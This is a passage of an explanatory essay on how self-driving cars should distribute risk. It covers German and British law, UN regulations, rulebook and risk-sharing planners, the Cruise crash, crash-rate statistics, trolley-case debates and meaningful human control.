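The Commission reconciles these two seemingly inconsistent statements by considering whether the victims are known when the decision is made. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because that would treat the passengers as mere instruments. A member of the Commission explained in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, that the state can identify the people on the plane, whereas an engineer who programs a car to reduce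 casualties does not know who the victims will be. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

The Commission considered programming of this kind justifiable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. A car that always protects the larger group would probably fail that test, since it does more for people who tend to walk in groups than for people who walk alone. The Commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person for several, but thought a different answer might be right when all of them are already in danger and the car can only choose how many to save. Its members could not agree on this case and asked for more research.

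The Commission's rules are the best-known public attempt to fix the hard choices in advance, but they deliberately leave some of them open, partly because the Commission doubted that anyone could write a rule for the hardest cases. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. The court decides this afterwards, with all the circumstances in front of it, and the Commission saw no ready way to turn such verdicts into a program. It gave the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, where a human driver can choose to go over the edge. If the car makes that choice, a programmer has decided that the driver should die, and the Commission thought that even a correct decision of this kind would take something away from the person it was made for.

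### What German law requires of a car

The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), summarizes the current position. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a car that drives itself within an approved area must have an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm. When the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must take into account how important each is and give human life the highest priority. When it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

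The Act neither bans offsetting nor requires a car to save the greater number. If a car must hit either one person or three, the developer can argue for either choice from the general duty to reduce harm. A 2022 decree, written with the Mercedes remark in mind, closed another gap by forbidding a car to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has the same two prohibitions, and it also has no rule on whether the number of people harmed should count.

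Supporters of the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics should admit that it applies even where using those characteristics would save lives. An older pedestrian is more likely to die than a younger one after an impact at the same speed, so a planner that used age to predict injuries would estimate harm more accurately. It would steer slightly towards the young in some cases and away from the old in others, depending on who was more likely to survive. Supporters can reply that people will not accept a car that assesses their frailty before choosing a path, and that today's sensors could hardly do so reliably.

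The Act deals with small dilemmas in more detail than large ones. If a taxi can pass a parked van only by crossing a solid line, it may not decide by itself to break the traffic rule. It must enter a "minimal-risk state", stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on, and then suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it. This is one national form of the human oversight that European law requires more widely. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger someone. The law therefore fixes in advance who decides whether the taxi may cross the line and which manoeuvres are ruled out, but not the decision itself.

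### Standards in Britain and at the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets general standards for self-driving vehicles without ranking harms. It lets the government authorize a vehicle that can drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must issue a Statement of Safety Principles to set out what is acceptably safe. Its aims under the Act are to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

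The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the statement in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. Hölzer warns that a system which reduces the total number of crashes can still shift risk from people in cars to pedestrians or cyclists. Such a fleet could meet the second aim. Whether it met the first would depend on how the principles are drafted, because they could compare the car with a careful driver on average or separately for each group of road users.

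United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries adopt, come closer to addressing a hard choice. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. Hölzer lists the regulation's three conditions for swerving to avoid a crash. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users, and it must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

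Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in any crash. A car that swerves has to predict the behaviour of everyone in the space it is moving into, including people its sensors have missed, and if it leaves the road it may also roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking adds less uncertainty, which is a good reason to make it the default for today's cars. But if the car cannot stop in time, the people straight ahead bear all the remaining risk, and under a fixed default they bear it every time. The case for the default weakens as prediction improves, so legislators would have to revisit it.

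The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, focuses more on how a manufacturer manages safety. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, report serious events to the authorities, send them regular reports and correct the safety problems it finds. The German commission similarly said in 2017 that manufacturers should keep observing the systems they had already delivered and improve them where possible and reasonable.

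### How a rule becomes software

A driver fills the gaps in a traffic code with common sense, but software needs a way to compare every possible path, even when all of them break some rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used on cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each path gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked.

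One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. This extends strict priority to cases where some rules are not ranked against each other.

In an invented example, a car is following a slow cyclist along a road with a solid centre line. The car has three options, and all of them satisfy the top rule, which is to avoid a collision. Below that are a rule to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room and a rule not to cross the line, which are not ranked against each other. The rule against delay is at the bottom.

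| Option | Room missing beside cyclist | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 m | 90 seconds |
| Pass within the lane | 0.6 m | 0 m | 5 seconds |
| Pass over the line | 0 m | 0.8 m | 5 seconds |

The rulebook requires the car to stay behind the bicycle, because doing so breaks only the lowest rule. The car would still have to stay there after an hour, with a queue of traffic behind the bicycle. If the car had to pass, the rulebook would not determine how, because each of the two ways of passing breaks a rule that the other obeys.

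Suppose the road authority adds a rule against holding up traffic for more than a minute, and ranks it below the rule on leaving cyclists room but above the rule against crossing a solid line. Staying behind the cyclist breaks the new rule by 30 seconds. Crossing the line to pass breaks only the lowest-ranked of the three rules, so it becomes the best option. Squeezing past the cyclist is still the worst. Anyone can read the amendment, work out its effect and object to it.

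A rulebook shows where nobody has made a decision, whereas a weighted sum hides those gaps because it always produces an answer. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook leave earlier decisions intact. For example, a city could rank two previously unranked rules without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. My cyclist amendment would reverse one, which is a reason for more debate before adopting it.

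Like Waymo's final check, a rulebook needs a threshold for collision risk, but the traffic code doesn't contain one. Without a threshold, the top rule would decide almost every case.

### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) built a planner around numbers of this kind, in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. For each possible path, the planner estimates every affected person's risk, again by multiplying probability by harm. It then combines five principles:

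- Keep the total risk to everyone low.
- Keep the differences between people's risks small.
- Give extra weight to the person who faces the worst harm.
- Give less weight to the risk of people who created the danger.
- Avoid any path above a maximum acceptable risk if another is available.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the first two principles can conflict. A car has to pass between a cyclist and oncoming traffic. If it keeps close to the cyclist, the cyclist's risk is 6 units and the passenger's is 1. If it moves over, each faces 4. The first path has the lower total, 7 against 8, so a planner that only minimizes total risk stays close to the cyclist. If the planner also adds the difference between the two risks, the scores become 12 and 8, and the car moves over. Giving that difference any weight above one fifth changes the car's path. The fairer path also causes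 slightly more expected harm, and German law gives no guidance on whether the gain in fairness justifies it.

The researchers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. It put less risk on other road users than a version designed to protect only its own occupants. This shows that engineers can build the principles into a working planner. It is weaker evidence about real streets, because the traffic was simulated and a statistical model estimated the injuries.

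Later work has turned to who should choose the numbers. The planner's developers wrote a further paper on the maximum acceptable risk. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025), whom Hölzer cites, argued that regulation of automated vehicles needs to "speak to code, not to humans". If the law contains only general words such as "reduce harm", developers still choose the weights privately, which is the practice this view set out to replace.

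### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of the traffic lane after some collisions, and it did so. This is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. The rule caused serious harm here because the software had misclassified the collision and the rule did not require a check for anyone underneath the car.

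German law might not have prevented this. Its implementing decree, in the version reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, requires the technical supervisor to investigate why a car entered the minimal-risk state before letting it drive on. But a car that is pulling over has not yet reached that state, so the check would have come too late. The manoeuvre plainly violated the Act's requirement of the greatest possible safety for everyone involved, but a car cannot apply that standard if it has not detected the person beneath it.

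Defenders of public rules reply that people can at least see, debate and amend a bad rule. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after certain collisions. Defenders think human correction should work this way, with people identifying the rule that produced the harm, writing a better one and applying it to every car at once, as Waymo also did when it changed a priority in its school bus recall. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a team drafting rules in advance could easily have missed the possibility.

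The reply is sound for public rules, but the pull-over rule was not public. It was part of a company's software, and outsiders learned of it because someone was hurt. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators, and in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report. By then, California had suspended the company's driverless permits. People can debate and amend a rule only if it is disclosed, so regulators have to be able to compel disclosure.

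### Correction as amendment

Amendment, unlike the other ways of correcting a machine, changes a stated ranking and leaves a record of the change. The German Act is an example. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), defined the minimal-risk state by the safety of other road users and third parties. The definition now in force adds the car's occupants and requires the car to stop in the safest place possible. The Act also lets passengers switch off the driving system, whereas the bill gave this power only to the technical supervisor. A reader can compare the two texts and argue about whether the new ranking is better, which nobody can do with two versions of a neural network.

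The bill also required a car's keeper to store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and allowed the federal motor transport authority to collect them as evidence for later amendments. In March 2026 parliament passed the Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which widened the exemptions available to test vehicles, among many other changes. Under the amended decree, the authority can exempt a test car even from section 1e, which includes the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, but someone on site must supervise the car throughout.

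When a law is amended, the developer of an end-to-end network must retrain it and then test whether it complies, or add a final check like Waymo's. *According to Whose Morals?* raises the concern that a program containing the rule will apply it blindly where a person would see an exception. More detailed rules give the developer less freedom to choose its own ranking, but create more situations in which following the rule is a mistake.

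Amending rules well also requires experience of how they work. Germany has some of the most explicit rules on whom a car may endanger, but it has had few chances to find out which of them are wrong. The German parliament's research service found in May 2026 that manufacturers had not introduced self-driving cars there in significant numbers. Earlier that year, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop systems that let the driver look away from the road, because of high costs and low demand. European approval for fully automated vehicles still covered only small series of up to 1,500 a year.

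## The view that fewer deaths and injuries are the right measure

Germany has few self-driving cars, but driverless taxis in American cities cover millions of miles a week. Some engineers and philosophers think developers can learn more from those taxis' crash figures than from surveys or statutes. They want developers to choose whatever way of driving kills and injures the fewest people, measure the results, and adjust.

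### Doubts about forced choices

Much of the public debate has been about forced choices, in which a car must hit one person or another. Philosophers call these trolley cases, after a puzzle about a runaway tram that Philippa Foot published in 1967. In these cases, a collision is certain, the car can still select whom to harm, and the outcome of each choice is known exactly. The Moral Machine's dilemmas are trolley cases.

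Engineers tend to find trolley problems unrealistic. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes a Google engineer, Chatham, who said the company's cars had never had to pick "between the baby stroller or the grandmother". If they did, he said, it would usually mean that someone had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Smith raised a similar puzzle himself in 2012, but by 2015, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, he thought such puzzles got too much attention compared with other questions about automated vehicles, chiefly how safe the cars must be before release.

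Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued more carefully that a car will seldom face an unavoidable collision and still have a real choice. If its systems have failed, it cannot choose. If it is moving slowly enough to choose, hitting a wall might only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill the pedestrian, so the two harms are no longer equal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably has too little control to choose.

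Himmelreich presents this as a worry, not a proof, because it depends on engineering facts. He also rejects the simpler argument that forced choices don't matter because they are rare. Rare events do happen over enough miles, and the software will do something when they do. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* points out that people drive perhaps 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a case that came up once in 12 billion miles would still occur about 1,000 times a year.

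That is a good reason to decide in advance what the car should do, but a weak reason to make forced choices the main subject. At the American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 130 people die over the same 12 billion miles. A developer who got the one forced choice right and changed nothing else would save very few of them.

### How ordinary driving decides who lives

Himmelreich would rather discuss a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs an exact speed for each combination of visibility, traffic behind and likelihood of pedestrians. Every car in the fleet will use the same speed for the same combination.

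Suppose a fleet approaches ten million crossings a day. At one approach speed, the chance of killing someone is one in a billion per crossing, and at a slightly higher speed it is two in a billion. No passenger could notice the difference, but over a year about four people would die at the slower speed and about seven at the faster one.

Developers can't find the right speed just by copying human drivers. Himmelreich cites studies showing that drivers' willingness to give way varies with the pedestrian's age, race and income. Some important decisions also come long before the car reaches a crossing. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) gives the example of a manufacturer that chooses a technology because it is cheap, although a more expensive one would make the car's decisions substantially better.

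Himmelreich does not think safety is the only consideration. A car that approaches more slowly protects pedestrians but delays everyone else, and he wants society to resolve that trade-off politically. People who would judge cars by results accept his account of ordinary driving and also claim that deaths and injuries should count for most.

De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, proposed a way to test ordinary driving directly. A driving examiner presumes that a person who passes has the common sense to cope with situations the test left out, but De Freitas and colleagues would not presume this of a car. They would still test how a driver behaves when aims conflict, which they consider the useful part of a dilemma, but with more realistic premises. They want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable,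 uniform (treating similar situations alike), comfortable and explainable.

A tester might park a van beside a crossing, vary how much of the pavement it hides, and record how early the taxi slows. The tester could repeat this after every software change, which fits De Freitas and colleagues' view that testing is a process rather than a single event.

### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

Philosopher Geoff Keeling thinks the critics have misunderstood what trolley cases are for. He was answering a draft of *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020), which said that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas would not help anyone build a car that does so better. Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) agreed about the engineering but compared the complaint to "criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver".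 In his view, philosophers use trolley cases to find out which features of an act make it right or wrong. Physicists likewise learn about real gases from a law about ideal gases, which don't exist.

In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd, or it can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians. A planner that only minimizes deaths must accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because the car would be allowing deaths instead of causing one, and he concludes that harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

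His other argument doesn't depend on that intuition. The uncertainty of real traffic affects the probabilities in a planner's weighted sum, but people have to set the severity scores separately, and a trolley case lets them do so without that uncertainty. An expert interviewed for *'That's just weird'* (2025) also saw value in programming cars for dilemmas, because it would "force us to really specify in code" what our principles are.

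The motorcyclist case also shows that the way a company counts crashes can imply a moral position. Suppose a company counts only crashes that involve its own cars. It would count the motorcyclist's death if its car accelerates, but not the pedestrians' deaths if the car brakes. The company is then treating killing as worse than letting die, perhaps without anyone having decided to. Keeling would probably welcome that result, but a strict believer in minimizing deaths would have to count the pedestrians' deaths too.

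### The case for releasing cars early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, asked how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They modelled 500 possible futures, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

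Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures. Much of the advantage comes from starting earlier, though the researchers also expected cars to improve faster as they covered more miles. Kalra cautioned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, so she thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles and stated that he had no influence on the work.

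The argument assumes that a regulator can tell when a car is 10% safer than a person. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do this.

### Measuring a car against human drivers

Outcome feedback starts with a benchmark, the rate of crashes, injuries or deaths among human drivers. Analysts adjust it to match the roads and conditions in which the automated cars drive, then compare it with the automated cars' rate. Developers change the system and analysts compare again. Doctors follow a similar cycle when they test defibrillator settings or revise the rules for allocating donor livers.

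Choosing the benchmark is partly a moral decision. The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and reported that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the rate would be about 0.64, assuming that drunk drivers cover few of the miles. A car could therefore be clearly safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober one.

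Analysts also have to count the same kinds of crashes for human drivers and machines. Human drivers don't report many of their minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles rises to 382 when it includes estimated unreported crashes. In 2023, after its first million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo suggested that one objective comparison would include only events that human drivers would typically report. It had had two such events.

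Location matters as much. Suppose a taxi fleet has 2.5 reported crashes per million miles in a busy city. That is worse than the national human rate of 1.9, but much better than the rate for human drivers in the same city if theirs is 4. Waymo therefore wants comparisons to account for road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and time of day. Ignoring driving conditions can also make the machines look safer than they are. Safety engineer Philip Koopman, in his mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), warned against comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

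A company that chooses its own benchmark can make its results look better by changing the benchmark. Waymo (2025) publishes its mileage, crash and benchmark files with links to earlier versions and explanations of changes in method, so outsiders can check whether it has done this.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one by luck. Suppose a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver, with F deaths per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). At the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, this chance is still 34% after 100 million miles, so a clean record over that distance proves little. For 95% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver, the distance must be long enough that a clean record would happen by luck only 5% of the time:

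e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/F ≈ 3/F

Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, a rate that would cover it in about 16 months. The figures for each city on Waymo's safety site add up to about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

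The required mileage rises with every death. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. The requirement also rises as human driving becomes safer. The American road safety agency NHTSA estimated a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which would raise the requirement for a fleet with no deaths to about 303 million miles.

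Even then, the developer has shown only that the car is no worse than a person. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to support stronger claims, all at 95% confidence. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
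| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates in the billions because they rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. Better statistics help most when a car is far safer than human drivers, because a large difference shows up sooner. If the difference is small, a handful of deaths can't provide much information about it, whatever formula is used.

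The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. A developer that retrains its software every few months will never drive 275 million miles with one version, so it has to assume that miles driven by the old software are still evidence about the new one.

### Learning from conflicts that hardly ever happen

Forced choices about whom to hit are much rarer than deaths. If one occurs every 12 billion miles, a developer whose fleet drives 4 million miles a week will wait an average of about 58 years to see a new rule for these choices used once. One case would not show whether the new rule was better. Developers can learn a great deal about approach speeds and following distances by counting deaths and injuries, but almost nothing about whom to hit. They can stage forced choices in simulation as often as they like, but they must rank the victims' claims to be spared before they can score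 the results.

Engineers can instead count something more common, such as injuries. This works well if injuries and deaths rise and fall together, but can be misleading if they don't. Suppose a software change cuts injuries by 20% but raises deaths by 20%. The change would look like a success, because at 4 million miles a week the developer could confirm the fall in injuries within about 40 weeks but would need decades to confirm the rise in deaths.

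### Who bears the remaining harm?

A falling total can also hide the shift of risk towards pedestrians that Hölzer warns about. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 30 of each. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, while pedestrian deaths rise by half. Koopman lists this kind of risk transfer and negligent driving among the things that net failure rates leave out.

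Manufacturers may have a financial reason to distribute risk unfairly. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost, so killing a high earner costs more. Himmelreich points out that this rewards a manufacturer for making its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. Nobody could detect such a policy from a city-wide total of deaths and injuries.

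Supporters of counting deaths and injuries reply that they can break the total down by type of road user. Waymo, for example, has reported separate reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In the invented city, a breakdown would show the extra pedestrian deaths, and a regulator could refuse to approve any fleet that leaves a group worse off than human drivers do.

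This reply is convincing for injuries, which are common enough to divide into groups, but deaths are too rare. If one in five people killed is a pedestrian, a fleet needs about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it is no worse for them, and a comparison between neighbourhoods would need even more. The regulator's condition is also a principle of fairness, which nobody can derive from the counts. The condition would allow a fleet that cut occupants' deaths by 80% and pedestrians' deaths by 1%, and pedestrians could reasonably ask why they had gained so little.

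## The view that a person must make or answer for the decision

Supporters of a fourth view think a person must either make a decision about who lives or answer for it. A pedestrian who asks why a fleet of self-driving cars protects its passengers better than people on foot, for example, wants somebody to justify that choice, and citing a crash rate does not justify it. Philosophers worked out much of the case for this view while debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. They made three claims that are easy to confuse: machines cannot deliberate about right and wrong, machines cannot act for the right reasons, and someone must be answerable for a death.

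### Machines that only run procedures

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that machines cannot make ethical decisions, however well they behave. In their view, a computer can only run algorithms, which manipulate symbols and numbers without understanding what they stand for. A network trained on pictures labelled "cat" does not know what a cat is. They say moral deliberation requires an understanding of ideas such as dignity and justice, and that people acquire this understanding through education and reflection and cannot reduce it to data.

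The weak step in this argument is the inference that a machine understands nothing because it runs algorithms. People understand dignity even though no single brain cell does, and philosophers still disagree about whether running the right algorithm could amount to understanding.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argued that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as a complete set of principles. They thought nobody could, because applying any such code mechanically would eventually be plainly wrong in some case. John Danaher, who set out their premises in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), objected that a machine can learn from sample cases without anyone writing the principles down. End-to-end driving networks learn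 in roughly this way. It remains open whether what they learn counts as judgement.

Even if machines cannot deliberate, their actions can be unjust. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine whose program turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no notion of age or sex, but its designers still have to change it. For cars, they propose that experts decide in advance which facts matter morally, and then program rules for reconciling people's competing claims to safety. One possible rule would always put a child pedestrian's safety ahead of the passengers'. German law would forbid a car from applying that rule when it must endanger either the child or the passengers, because the rule ranks lives by age.

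If Evans and colleagues are right, correcting how a car ranks harms can make it behave more as people have reason to want, but cannot give it better reasons of its own.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also gave an argument that applies even if a machine chooses as well as a person. They started from a premise in the ethics of war, that anyone who takes a life should do so for the right reasons. They added that acting for a reason requires something like a belief or a desire, which a machine lacks. They concluded that a killing by a machine is wrong in one respect even if a good soldier would have killed the same person. They compared the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the laws of war but is unmoved by moral reasons, and thought that a policy of recruiting such soldiers would be objectionable.

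It is harder to say how much this should count. Danaher describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier means 15 more attacks on the wrong target. Purves and his co-authors accept that a machine's much better conduct could outweigh their objection. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further, arguing that because real soldiers sometimes act from bad motives, a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

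The argument is weaker still for vehicles. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that nearly every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars, and treats this one as a special attempt to rule out weapons alone. The two machines do differ in that a weapon's task is to select people to attack, whereas a car's is to avoid hitting anyone. The speed at which a fleet's cars approach crossings does determine how many pedestrians die, but a pedestrian has little reason to care why a car stopped if it stopped in time.

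### Who answers for a death?

Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills a civilian. The programmer could not foresee the decision, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Nobody is then responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, so on Sparrow's premises it is wrong to use the weapon.

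The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the point about the machine and proposes that engineers build military robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it. Blame would then be another form of correction. A robot that behaves better after people blame it may well be safer, but a bereaved family would still want to know who deployed it.

A better reply to Sparrow, at least for cars, is that the gap in responsibility appears when investigators look only at the moment of the crash. Nobody at Cruise decided that a car should drag a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, but people there had decided that the cars should pull over after some collisions and that cars with this rule were ready for public roads. They can be asked to justify both decisions.

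The claim about answerability is the most robust of the three. Even if a machine could deliberate and act for good reasons, a victim's family could still demand an explanation from the company that released it, just as a patient's family can from a hospital that employs a competent surgeon. Only a machine that could itself answer for its actions would weaken that demand. The claim about right reasons would also hold if machines could deliberate, since a machine might reach sound verdicts without being moved by them. But the claim about deliberation, if it alone were true, would give little reason to keep a person involved, because a machine that cannot deliberate might still be the safest one available and have a company that fully answers for it.

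### The case against building moral machines

Some ethicists conclude that engineers should stop trying to build machines that reason morally. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons supporters usually give and found none good enough.

One argument for machines that make moral decisions is that they are inevitable, because robots are entering hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in such a place is different from having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also cite Corti, a program that estimates the risk of a heart attack from an emergency caller's speech and breathing, while the operator still makes the decision.

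Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also respond to supporters who expect moral machines to prevent harm. They point out that engineers already prevent harm by other means, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, or by restricting where people use a machine. They also doubt that a machine should police its users, because a car that won't start for anyone who has been drinking could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. And if machines did turn out to reason better than people, people who left moral decisions to them might lose the skill. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would call well-designed machines "safe robots" rather than moral ones.

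In a joint response by machine ethicists and commentators, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) describe the field's aim more broadly, to include machines that are "implicitly ethical", meaning designed to avoid unethical consequences. On that definition, safe robots already belong to machine ethics, so part of the dispute is about how to define the field.

A safe design does not always settle how a machine should divide risk between people. A sensor in a lift door protects the person in the doorway with almost no downside for anyone else, but a car passing between a cyclist and oncoming traffic has to divide the risk between the cyclist and its passenger. The car also cannot just advise a person, as Corti does, when the person has no time to act. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that a machine needs no moral reasoning of its own to divide the risk, but somebody still has to reason about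 how to divide it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats had demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) defined it by two conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people have reason to spare cyclists, a self-driving car must detect cyclists and adjust its driving to them. The tracing condition requires that people can always trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible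 for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine while it operates. A defibrillator can meet both while the patient is asleep, if the doctor who set the waiting time understood the device and chose the setting in the patient's interest. A car can fail both even when the driver's hands are on the wheel, if the driver misunderstands what the software can do and the software does not respond to hazards that any driver would want to avoid.

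### Turning reasons into requirements for a car

In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) tried to build the tracking condition into a car. Suryana first interviewed experts on automated vehicles about which human reasons should influence a manoeuvre, with overtaking a cyclist as the case study. Their reasons ranged from broad norms to details of vehicle handling, and several often applied at once.

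The dissertation then expresses such reasons in a form that software can evaluate. A supervisory layer works alongside the existing planner, so developers do not need to design a new controller. The layer scores each possible path by how well it serves each reason, combines the scores for each person affected, and accounts for the balance between people before selecting one.

The numbers below and the balancing rule are invented. The numbers show how well two paths serve three parties when a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line.

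| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Road authority | Average | Gap between best and worst served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Pass over the line | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the car compares only the averages, it stays behind the bicycle. If it subtracts half the gap from each average, staying scores 0.3 and passing scores 0.4, so the car crosses the line to pass. The strict rulebook applied to a similar case earlier would have kept it behind the bicycle indefinitely.

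A developer who adopts this approach has to specify whose reasons count, measure how well a path serves those reasons, and let the results change the car's path. The resulting ranking is easier to inspect than a single penalty score, but it can still be wrong. The road authority could fairly ask who decided that an impatient passenger's interests should help override a traffic rule.
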